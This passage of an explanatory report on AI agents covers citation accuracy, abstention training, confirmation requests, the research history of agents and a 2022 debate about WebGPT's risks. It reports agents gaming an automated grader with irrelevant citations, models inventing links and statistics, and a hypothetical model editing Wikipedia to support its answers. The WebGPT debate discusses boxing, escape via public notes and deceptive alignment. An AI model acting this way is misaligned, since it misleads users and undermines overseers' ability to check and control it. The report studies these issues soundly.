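Most agents rely on software to store what they find, though Sang and colleagues describe experiments that move some of this storage into the model. One system, MemoryLLM, updates a set of internal memory tokens as it reads. But when many people use the same model, software still has to save each person's memories, keep them separate and delete them on request.

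Sang and colleagues expect the move from pipelines to model-native agents to last until about 2027, and the remaining software to become standard infrastructure after that. They acknowledge that many engineers disagree, still describing working agents as "90% engineering, 10% intelligence". The two views are compatible if most of that engineering is storage, connections and permissions, because better training would then remove some of a scaffold's instructions but leave most of its code.

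Training can make a model more likely to ask permission, but it doesn't guarantee it, as ChatGPT agent's missed confirmations showed. Code can block every call to `book_flight`, but if the agent books through an airline's website, the scaffold may receive only an instruction to click at a certain point on the screen, with nothing to mark it as a purchase. The developer then has to rely on the model to recognise the button and ask first, or add a second system that checks the screen before each click.

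## Citations, source displays and uncertainty signals

An AI research assistant usually cites sources for its claims and may say how sure it is. An assistant that can act will often ask before it spends money or sends a message. These features all seem to be meant for a person. We can check whether each has other uses by asking whether an agent that works alone would do its job any worse without it. For citations, the answer depends on whether the developer removes them from the finished agent or from its training.

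### How models produce citations

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called ALCE and compared several methods. The simplest is ordinary RAG with numbered passages and an instruction to cite them, so the model writes the numbers into its answer as it goes. In another, the model answers from memory, and software then attaches the best-matching passage to each sentence.

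On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's answers contained about as many of the expected facts with either method (40.4% and 38.3%). But the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of sentences with the first method and 26.7% with the second, in which software finds the passages after the answer is written. A passage found this way may be about the right subject but not contain the claim.

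WebGPT collected its references first, while browsing, and then wrote its answer from them.

### Recall and precision

ALCE scores citations in two ways. Recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support. Precision is the share of citations that help to support a sentence. Suppose a model writes four sentences about a bridge:

| Sentence | Passages cited | What they contain | Supported? | Citations that count |
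|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | 1 | The opening date | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Its architect studied in Vienna. | 1, 2, 3 | Passage 2 names the architect, and passage 3 describes her education | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| It carries 40,000 cars a day. | 4 | A figure of 30,000 | No | 0 of 1 |
| Lorries may not use it. | None | | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%.

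In the second sentence, passage 1 doesn't count because it can't support the claim alone and the other two passages support it without passage 1. Passage 2 can't support the claim alone either, but it counts because only it connects the bridge to the woman in passage 3. If two passages each supported the whole sentence, both would count, because Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalise extra evidence, which readers may value in medical advice, for example.

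ALCE uses a separate language model to decide whether a passage supports a sentence. The model agreed with human judges 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. Neither metric measures whether the passage is true or whether the answer is complete. A system could score nearly perfectly on both by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also scores correctness and fluency.

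*DeepTRACE* (2025) adds a measure of thoroughness, the share of all possible accurate citations that an answer includes. In its example, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, when ten accurate citations were possible. Its citation accuracy is therefore 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10.

### How accurate citations are

Some cited pages don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and research agents and found that 5% to 18% did not open. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these may have been real. The deep research mode of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%. OpenAI's deep research had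 a rate of 3.5%, and most of its dead links had once worked.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations, then used a language model to judge each claim against its source. The table gives five of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
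|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The figures in the last column are probably too low. The judge compared each claim with one source at a time, so a claim that needed two sources, like the one about the architect, would fail on both. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any it was not meant to support. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

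More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too much material. Another possibility is that longer research leads to more specific claims, which are harder to match to a single page.

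*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured recall in three leading open-source research systems. Recall was 58.7% for NVIDIA's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model than the ones the other two use to write their reports.

### Whether people check

Unsupported claims would do less harm if readers checked the sources. None of these three studies recorded whether anyone did, but checking every link would take a long time. Rao and colleagues counted an average of 113 links per question from Gemini's deep research and 41 from OpenAI's. At two minutes a link, checking them all would take almost four hours for Gemini and about 80 minutes for OpenAI.

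Careful checking can be slow. The graduate students who checked sentences for Hirsch and colleagues spent about ten minutes on each one, although they had to compare it with everything an agent had received, not just one page. Nakano and colleagues found that even the people they paid to judge WebGPT's answers had trouble spotting subtle errors.

The WebGPT paper also raised the concern that citations would make people check less. WebGPT's answers looked more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because of the references, and people already tend to trust automated systems too readily. OpenAI's announcement of the project warned that this "air of authority" could hide basic errors. Neither publication measured the effect, but the newer figures suggest how it could happen. Someone who opened a few of GPT-5.4's links and skimmed the pages would nearly always find a real page about the right subject,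 and might conclude that the claims were sound even though about half of them had failed the check.

### An agent can act without citing

In the flight example, the fares are already in the context when the model calls `book_flight`, so a footnote citing their source would not change the booking. Agents can also learn to search without citing anything, as in Search-R1, where the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

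ALCE provides some evidence that citation quality and answer quality are separate. On questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, ChatGPT covered more of the expected points when it answered from memory (18.6%) than when it had passages to cite (12.0%), but its citations supported far fewer of its sentences (15.5% compared with 51.1%).

Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer each question four times and kept the answer with the highest citation recall, which improved the citations without making the answers more accurate. On the forum questions, recall rose from 51.1% to 69.3%, but the share of expected points covered fell from 12.0% to 11.4%. On the ambiguous questions, recall rose by 11 percentage points and correctness barely changed.

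The same seems to hold for long reports, up to a point. TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality, with a quarter of the citation recall. But Hirsch and colleagues found that TrajectoryKit often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. An agent that used such a report would be acting on a made-up number, and removing the citations would leave the number in place and make it harder to catch.

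### References as a training signal

Nakano and colleagues had a more practical reason for requiring references than helping eventual users. The people who compared WebGPT's answers during training had to judge whether they were accurate. Instead of researching each claim, a rater could check whether a quoted passage supported it, which is easier and leaves less room for disagreement. The reward model also received each answer's references.

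WebGPT's raters would have had a harder job without references, and the training data would probably have contained more mistakes. The main experiments did not include a version trained without references, so how much worse the model would have become is unknown.

Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that training with this use of references favours sources that raters find convincing, even when they don't represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. OpenAI expected more capable models to be better at choosing persuasive sources, and hoped to counter this with debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides of a claim.

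### Citations for automated graders

Later researchers replaced the human raters with a language model. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on questions that require several facts. They split each question into short statements that a correct solution should establish. For the bridge, these might be that a certain woman designed it and that she studied in Vienna. An attempt gets credit for a statement only if the final response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the answer.

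The reward combines this credit with the usual score for a correct answer:

```
reward = correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × share / best share)
```

Here `correct` is 1 or 0, `share` is the fraction of statements that earned credit, and `best share` is the highest fraction among all attempts at the question. If two attempts both give the right answer, but one establishes every statement and the other only 40% of them, ordinary training would give each a reward of 1, while this formula gives them 1 and 0.82. The model therefore learns more from the attempt that established every statement. A wrong answer gets 0 however well the agent cites it.

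This raised average scores on four search benchmarks by 5.1 points for a small model and 2.6 for a larger one, compared with training on correct answers alone. With the context window doubled for the test, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points. The agents trained only on correct answers had learned to guess from the last few clues in a question without checking the rest.

The experiment doesn't establish how much of the gain came from the citations. Every version of the new reward required them, so the gain may be due mainly to splitting the question into statements. A grader could in principle compare those statements with everything the agent had read, although citations narrow the material to a few pages.

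Agents also learned to satisfy the automated grader with irrelevant material. When the researchers stopped requiring statements to connect to the answer, agents found people and places that fitted individual statements but had nothing to do with the answer. The grader also counts at most 20 cited pages per response, so that an agent can't earn credit by citing everything. OpenAI had foreseen a similar problem with human raters.

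Citations can also show which part of a search was useful. GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STAMP*, found that 83.5% of the steps in correct attempts turned up none of the evidence the question required, while 7.0% of the steps in incorrect attempts did turn some up. Their software takes each cited page that supports a needed fact and looks in the log for the step at which the page's address first appeared. It then changes that step's advantage:

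```
if advantage > 0:  new = advantage × (1 + credit)
if advantage < 0:  new = advantage × (1 - credit)
```

A credit of 0.2 raises a useful search from +1 to +1.2 in a successful attempt and from −1 to −0.8 in a failed one. Training still discourages the search in a failed attempt, but less strongly. Accuracy rose by 2.0, 5.5 and 3.0 points on three benchmarks.

In both experiments, the training method would not work without citations. But the finished agent doesn't consult them when it searches, so a developer could presumably tell it to stop writing them without making its searches worse.

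### Keeping track of sources between agents

A list of sources on a screen displays provenance, the record of where information came from. An agent working without a person watching does not need the display, but it may still need the record, particularly when several agents share the work.

In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, some agents search the web and summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. The orchestrator may never receive the full pages. If a note comes without a source, the orchestrator can't tell whether the claim came from a web page or another agent made it up.

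These records often picked up errors before they reached the final report. Agents that summarised a single page made few mistakes, but AI-Q's note-writing agent made them in 70.8% of sampled sentences. The orchestrator caused 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and most of these were citation mistakes, such as leaving out the source of a claim that had one. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited a note's internal number instead of a web page, which doesn't help a reader or another program find the source.

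Hirsch and colleagues then told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On a larger set of questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the notes had almost the same effect. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so either gain could be due to chance, and the overall quality of the reports did not change. Under this instruction, though, one agent uses citations to decide which of another agent's claims to accept, with no human reader involved.

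An agent can also check its own citations. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and whether the archive has a copy. The share of broken links in their answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere in the paper, they class 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool can't tell whether a page supports the claim it is cited for.

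### Confidence as a reason to stop

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. People can make some use of a vague "probably", but software that has to decide whether to act or stop needs a number or a fixed reply such as "not enough information".

Suppose an agent finds a cheap, non-refundable fare that seems to match a traveller's dates. Buying now saves her $30 if the agent is right and loses her $400 if it is wrong, so buying is worthwhile on average only if the agent has more than a 93% chance of being right (400 / 430). At 95%, she gains $8.50 on average. If the agent reports 95% but is right only 80% of the time, she loses $56 on average. Overconfidence can therefore cost more in an agent than in an assistant, whose user might check the dates before paying.

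Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to admit doubt, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0 and a guess might score 1. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, added a reward for declining to answer. Its size depends on p, the share of attempts in which an earlier version of the model got the question right:

```
reward for declining = 1 - p^0.2
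```

If the model gets a question right half the time, answering earns 0.5 on average and declining earns about 0.13, so the model should answer. If it gets a question right one time in twenty, answering earns 0.05 on average and declining earns about 0.45, so it should decline. The software also adjusts the reward when the model declines too often or too rarely across a batch of questions.

They tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters that searched Wikipedia to answer questions with several parts:

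| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Added reward for declining | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The model gave up about two correct answers in every hundred and avoided about 16 wrong ones. This is usually a good trade for an agent that acts on its answers. But the reward needs careful design. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead gave a fixed reward of just 0.05 for declining, a model that hadn't first learned to search from examples declined 99.9% of the questions.

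This is good evidence that an agent can learn when to stop. The experiment didn't test whether the agent could also use its uncertainty to decide when to search again or ask the user, which may matter more in practice. Ferrazzi and colleagues' agent often misjudged whether a factual claim needed a search, and agents in OSWorld 2.0 guessed when they should have asked.

### Confirmation requests

An agent may ask a person for information or for permission. In the OSWorld 2.0 expense claim, only the user could resolve the inconsistency in the evidence, so an agent that never asked would have to guess. By contrast, an agent that has already found the right flight could buy it without asking permission and finish sooner, but the person would lose a chance to catch a mistake.

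When ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation, the user can review what it has done so far and then let it continue or correct it. Besides the overall rate given earlier, OpenAI reported separate results for three kinds of critical action:

| Type of action | Asked first |
|---|---|
| All actions that require confirmation | 91.0% |
| Changing who has access to a file | 100.0% |
| Sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% |
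| Completing financial transactions | 100.0% |

The results for critical actions are impressive, but they measure only recall, so a model that asked for confirmation before every click would score 100% in every row. OpenAI did not report how often the agent asked when it didn't need to, and people who get unnecessary requests are likely to start approving requests without reading them.

If a user approves requests out of habit, high recall offers little protection. Suppose the agent asks before 91% of its mistaken actions, and the user reads one request in five closely enough to notice a mistake. Confirmation would stop only about 18% of mistaken actions (0.91 × 0.2). Raising the agent's recall to 100% would increase this to 20%, whereas getting the user to read half the requests that closely would increase it to about 46%. Developers might therefore do more good by cutting unnecessary requests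 than by perfecting recall.

When nobody is there, a request for permission either stops the run or needs an automatic answer. On the most sensitive sites, such as email and banking, ChatGPT agent's Watch Mode pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This is safer, but the agent can't sort someone's email overnight. A developer who wants that could have the software approve every request, but this gives no more protection than having no requests at all.

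A request for approval can still be useful when software evaluates it instead of a person. The request marks an action as important, and the scaffold could then refuse any payment above $500, hold an email for an hour so the user can cancel it, or pass the decision to a second model. A spending limit avoids the fatigue that people feel when they review many requests. But it can check only what the request contains, so it would approve a $412 ticket for the wrong day.

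## Whether the techniques began in products or in agent research

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, researchers were already training programs to operate websites with a mouse and keyboard. Agents can seem to have inherited their techniques from assistants because most people used web search, tool calls and code execution in ChatGPT before they used an agent. Which came first depends partly on whether we date a technique by its first publication, the first time a company trained the skill into a widely used model, or its first wide use. For screen control, those dates are roughly 2017, 2024 and 2025.

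### Operating websites before ChatGPT

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform for training agents that used low-level mouse and keyboard actions. Real websites change often, which makes experiments hard to repeat, so the researchers built offline copies from saved traffic between browser and site. Crowdworkers wrote tasks as questions and demonstrated how to answer them on the real sites, so even this early agent research involved finding answers.

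The agents learned through imitation and reinforcement learning. They completed a range of tasks, but the paper concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018), Liu, Guu and colleagues explain that tasks such as booking a flight were hard to learn because one mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions, so an untrained agent may never earn a reward. If a task takes five clicks and each page has 20 buttons, only one of them right, an agent that clicks at random would succeed on average once in 3.2 million attempts (20⁵). *Learning to Navigate the Web*, also from 2018, addressed this problem by generating smaller practice tasks. Its agent handled forms with up to 100 elements and reached a 100%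 success rate on several difficult tasks without human demonstrations.

The WebGPT paper cites this line of research, but only as related work on automating tasks other than question answering. The evidence of a direct link to ChatGPT agent is better. Casey Chu told Sequoia Capital that the project's lineage went back to about 2017 and that its computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2". Asked what had changed, he credited scale, guessing that training used something like 100,000 times as much computation. His team had also spent two or three years getting the model to understand web pages well enough for reinforcement learning to work.

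Later research also kept the combination of copied websites and automatic scoring. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) describes an agent trained with reinforcement learning for WebArena, whose 812 tasks run on sites that researchers can host themselves. A script checks the final state of the page to decide whether the agent succeeded. Browser agents now draw on work from both fields, and *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) cites WebGPT and World of Bits.

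### A language model directing a robot

By 2022, robotics researchers were using language models to choose actions. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented SayCan, a system for a robot in an office kitchen. If someone says they have spilled a drink, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the robot can't use one. SayCan therefore limits the model to a list of skills the robot has learned, each with a short description such as "find a sponge".

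The language model estimates how likely each skill is to be the right next step. A second model, trained with reinforcement learning, looks at the camera image and estimates how likely the skill is to succeed at that moment. The software multiplies the two:

```
score = p(right next step) × p(succeeds now)
```

Suppose no sponge is in view. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but their chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The software then adds this step to the text and scores every skill again, until the model chooses "done".

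In a mock kitchen, SayCan planned correctly for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74%. In a real kitchen, these figures were 81% and 60%. Without the second model's estimates, only 67% of plans were correct. Long instructions were among the hardest. SayCan carried out only 47% of them, mostly because the language model stopped too soon, for example after bringing one of two objects.

SayCan's list of described skills, published about a year before OpenAI's function calling, resembles the list of tools that developers now give an agent. However, SayCan's model ranked fixed options, while a model that calls functions also writes the arguments. SayCan also shows the influence of chatbots, because Ahn and colleagues wrote its planning prompt as a conversation between a user and a robot.

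### Question answering before chatbots

Research on question answering is older than both chatbots and language-model agents. Nakano and colleagues trace part of WebGPT's background to IBM's Watson, which combined machine learning with an external store of knowledge and beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* RAG and similar systems later combined language models with external knowledge. Nakano and colleagues also cite two projects that treated search as a series of actions. In 2019, Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a system to search and scroll through a document. In 2021, Adolphs and colleagues trained a system to find a short answer by sending several queries in a row.

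Facebook AI Research connected a conversational model to a search engine in July 2021, about five months before WebGPT. For *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) collected 9,633 conversations between pairs of people. One person chose an interest, such as tennis, and the other could search the web before replying. The researchers trained one model to write search queries and another to write replies. The software sent each query to Bing and gave the second model five of the resulting pages.

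People then talked with this system and with a similar model that had no search. They judged 46.5% of the search system's replies knowledgeable and 5.3% factually incorrect, compared with 38.6% and 7.1% for the other model.

Facebook's system wrote a query, received the pages and replied, whereas WebGPT could follow links and search again after reading. Facebook's training conversations contained few examples of repeated search, since people averaged only 1.19 queries each time they searched. Facebook connected a chatbot to live search earlier, but WebGPT worked more like an agent. Nakano and colleagues cite other work by Shuster but not the Facebook paper, so there is no sign that WebGPT's design came from it. Komeili and colleagues did look beyond conversation, suggesting that future systems use the internet for "goal-directed tasks".

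### ReAct belongs to both fields

ReAct, from October 2022, is the hardest case to classify. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, used one prompting pattern for both question answering and agent tasks. They described it as an enlarged set of actions:

```
available actions = A ∪ L
```

Here A contains actions that affect something outside the model, such as a search. L contains any text the model might write as a thought, which changes only the context. For example, the model might write that a page doesn't give a date and that it should search for the author instead.

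The main experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without further training. The prompts contained a few worked examples in which people had written their thoughts between actions. The researchers made a second set of prompts without the thoughts to measure how much the thoughts contributed.

Two of the four tests used Wikipedia. HotpotQA's questions need facts from at least two passages, and FEVER requires the model to judge whether a claim is true. The model could search for a page, look up text on it or finish with an answer. The other two tests required longer series of actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a house, with goals such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp. WebShop is an imitation online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the model has to buy something that meets a customer's requirements. In these two tests, the model chose when to write a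 thought.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without actions | 29.4% | 56.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Actions without reasoning | 25.7% | 58.9% | 45% | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% | 71% | 40.0% |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5% | 89.5% | 37% | 29.1% |

The ALFWorld figures are the best of six prompts for the two prompting methods and the best of eight runs for the trained system. ReAct averaged 57%, still higher than the best result without reasoning.

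Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about 2 points on the Wikipedia tests, 10 on WebShop and 26 on ALFWorld. Without thoughts, the model often failed to divide an ALFWorld goal into steps or lost track of what it had done. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without search. The best result on that test, 35.1%, came from using ReAct first and, if it hadn't answered within seven steps, taking the most common answer from 21 attempts at reasoning alone.

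Yao and colleagues examined samples of right and wrong answers to HotpotQA questions. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures without search and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

The paper's sources are equally mixed. Yao and colleagues say that ReAct builds on Inner Monologue, a robotics system that extended SayCan by telling the language model what had happened after each action. They also loosely compare their actions-only prompt to WebGPT, and cite SimpleTOD, a 2020 dialogue system that trained a language model to decide on calls to other software. WebShop drew partly on earlier web agents. In notes titled *World of Bits* (2022), one of its developers describes the 2017 paper of the same name as part of WebShop's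 core inspiration.

ReAct helped most on agent tasks, which is some reason to classify it as agent research. However, the researchers trained the pattern into a model's weights only for question answering, by fine-tuning smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful runs. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method they tried on the 62-billion-parameter model. If the technique is dated from this first trained version, it looks more like a technique for answering questions.

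### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

In spring 2023, two people outside the large AI companies released agents that became very popular with programmers. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, made AutoGPT, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, made BabyAGI. Both programs called OpenAI's general models through its public API, so neither project trained its own model.

AutoGPT combined web search, files, code execution and a searchable memory. Its prompt instructed the model to give its thoughts, a plan, self-criticism and a command, much like ReAct's mix of thoughts and actions. By default, users had to approve each command, but they could let it run continuously. It came out more than two months before OpenAI trained models for function calling, so it relied on the prompt to get commands in the right format.

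BabyAGI was a much shorter program organised around a list of tasks:

```
while tasks:
    task = take_first(tasks)
    result = model(objective, task, search(memory, task))
    save(memory, task, result)
    tasks = reorder(tasks + new_tasks(objective, result))
```

The model did the first task, suggested new ones based on the result and put the list in order. The memory used vector search, as RAG does.

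Users reported that both agents went round in circles, forgot what they had done and ran up large bills. These reports are not controlled tests, but BabyAGI's design shows how these problems could arise. The early version did not test whether it had met its objective. If each completed task adds two more, a list that starts with one task has 11 left after ten are done. The program also saved each result without checking it.

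By April 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI had most of the parts of a present-day agent, but they were not reliable. Their models had not been trained on long tasks, as later models were, which might have taught them to notice a dead end. They tended to repeat themselves, as ReAct had already done on questions that took only a few steps.

### From assistants to agents and back

Coding agents are a clear example of agents that developed from a product for people. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* describes a move from autocomplete, which suggests code while a programmer types, to an agent that works alone for up to 30 minutes and submits a finished set of changes. To prepare the model for real software projects, OpenAI had to train it beyond competitive programming, where problems are short and self-contained.

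Screen control moved in the opposite direction, from research on web agents to ordinary ChatGPT users, who got it through ChatGPT agent. Some of them use the agent as an assistant. Edward Sun, who helped build it, told Sequoia Capital that he uses it interactively for coding, to get a function or a suggestion, and prefers Codex for well-defined problems that he can hand over completely.

Memory may also have moved from agent research to products. In April 2023, Park and colleagues described simulated characters that wrote and searched their own memories, and OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT in 2024. This order is consistent with OpenAI taking the idea from the simulation, but doesn't establish it.

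### Three kinds of priority

The table gives an early example of each kind of priority for seven components of a current agent. The paper listed for code execution is PAL (2022), in which a language model answered maths questions by writing short programs for an interpreter to run. The last column is the least certain because companies seldom disclose everything they train a model to do. The word "by" marks a skill that some company may have trained earlier.

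| Component | Early paper | Early mass product | Early training into a widely used model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and web search | Lewis and colleagues, 2020 (question answering) | Bing's chatbot, February 2023 (assistant) | By February 2025, OpenAI's deep research |
| Repeated search | Adolphs and colleagues, 2021 (question answering) | Google's Deep Research, December 2024 (assistant) | By February 2025, OpenAI's deep research |
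| Tool calls | SimpleTOD, 2020 (dialogue) | ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 (assistant) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, June 2023 |
| Reasoning between actions | Yao and colleagues, 2022 (both) | Code Interpreter, July 2023 (assistant) | By February 2025, OpenAI's deep research |
| Code execution | PAL, 2022 (question answering) | Code Interpreter, July 2023 (assistant) | By February 2025, OpenAI's deep research |
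| Memory the model can write | Park and colleagues, 2023 (agents) | ChatGPT's memory, 2024 (assistant) | No clear public evidence |
| Screen control | Shi and colleagues, 2017 (agents) | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 (agent) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |

Assistants mostly came first, if the measure is wide use. Six of the seven components, all but screen control, first reached a mass audience in a product that answered people.

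Judged by first publication, none of the seven techniques began in a mass product. Four come from research on question answering or dialogue, two from research on agents, and ReAct from both. RAG came out of question-answering research more than two years before ChatGPT, though the usual account tends to group that research with assistants. This column also favours researchers, because companies often don't publish their ideas. An engineer may have built any of these techniques earlier without writing a paper.

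The origin of trained skills is less clear, because the purpose of the training varied with the skill. OpenAI offered function calling to developers with examples that mostly suited assistants, and it trained deep research to write reports for people. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to control a screen so that it could carry out tasks.

The answer also depends on how broadly one defines a component. Siri was passing spoken requests to other software by 2011, so a table that included voice assistants would put them first for tool calls. A table limited to large language models would leave out the 2017 web agents and date the start of screen control several years later.

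## Whether building tools for people mainly builds agents

Most of the techniques in this report reached the public in AI assistants, and agents now use all of them. Some critics conclude that a company improving a research assistant is mainly helping people build agents. In 2022, participants on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, argued about whether this was true of WebGPT, and several made predictions that we can now check.

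### The dispute over WebGPT

The debate began when Jacob Hilton, who had led the WebGPT project, tried to correct what he saw as common misconceptions about OpenAI. He estimated that about 100 of its researchers worked on capabilities (making models more powerful), 30 on alignment (making them do what people intend) and 15 on policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, put the alignment number at around 10 because he counted projects such as WebGPT as mostly capabilities research.

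Habryka described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet". He didn't think that GPT-3 with a browser was dangerous, but he considered this one of the worst directions for AI to take. In his view, it rewards a model for pursuing goals online, where its actions can have permanent effects and people can't supervise them all. He guessed that the project would mainly draw more people into similar work, and said that the startup Adept already seemed to be doing some. He also expected web access to make AI much more profitable, leaving less time to make powerful systems safe.

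His label fits only part of the project. OpenAI trained some versions with reinforcement learning on the live web, but the best one relied on imitation and sampling.

Hilton replied that he had wanted to explore truthfulness and scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI on work they can't easily check. *AI Safety Concepts Writeup WebGPT*, an introduction for general readers, quotes him on the danger of models "deliberately trying to trick us". He explained his reasons at length in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (LM stands for language model and AGI for artificial general intelligence). He proposed training models to avoid "negligent falsehoods", false statements that a model could have recognised as too likely to be wrong. He thought this would be good practice for aligning more powerful systems, because a model that tells a negligent falsehood is failing to do something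 people want and it can do.

He had in mind an assistant product that would handle any reasonable task someone could do through text, as long as it didn't require side effects in the real world. In ordinary use, 99.9% of the claims it made without a caveat would be free of negligent falsehoods.

Habryka later wrote that he was surprised by how much safety concerns had motivated the project, and that he would probably revise his view of the people involved. This didn't resolve the dispute, since researchers with good intentions can still speed up something harmful.

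### How much safety comes from withholding the web

The WebGPT paper warns about live web access, though Nakano and colleagues thought the immediate risk was very low given how little the browser could do. If a model with access to forms happened to edit Wikipedia to support an answer, they expected reinforcement learning to reinforce that behavior, even if no human demonstrator had done it. They argued that the burden of proving a model safe should rise with its capabilities, and that this should cover web access during training as well as after release. They also suggested tripwire tests that could catch a model exploiting its access early on.

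Hilton thought the general worry about letting AI out of its box was worth taking seriously, but weak. He argued that more capable models need less access to cause harm, so restrictions would have to be severe to help much, and severe restrictions would hold back research. He preferred to find problems while the stakes were low, with monitoring in place. But in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, he wrote that developers should think carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects.

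Habryka thought the first part of this sounded like a reason for stricter limits. He also thought partial limits would help, since a model without web access would find it harder to learn how the world works or how to manipulate people. He noted that many safety plans rely on stopping an AI from keeping long-term memories, which is almost impossible if it has direct access to the internet. An agent that can fill in forms could leave itself a note on a public page, though WebGPT couldn't post anything.

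Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, defended the project. He had a stake in it, since Nakano and colleagues thank him and Beth Barnes for suggesting it. He argued that giving a weak model more access is a safer way to make AI more useful than building a stronger model. In his view, most of the catastrophic risk comes from models that optimise in ways people don't understand, or that only appear to share people's aims. He thought a model clever enough to be dangerous with a browser would probably be dangerous without one, because a useful AI would have better opportunities to do harm inside the company, such as while helping to improve its successors.

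This argument depends on whether a company that gave up web access would build a smarter model to compensate. If so, the restriction could backfire. If the company would simply sell a less useful product, the restriction would cost money and might reduce risk a little. Since 2022, the leading companies have made their models both much stronger and much better connected, so there is little sign that they used access as a substitute for intelligence.

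Christiano also disagreed about speed, attributing almost all acceleration to larger models and to products that bring in money, attention and further investment. He thought WebGPT's direct risk was tiny, and said he would see things differently if it accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's work. He thought the best argument against the project was that an impressive demonstration might attract more people to the field. He could imagine this making publication harmful overall, but didn't believe it did.

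### What happened after WebGPT

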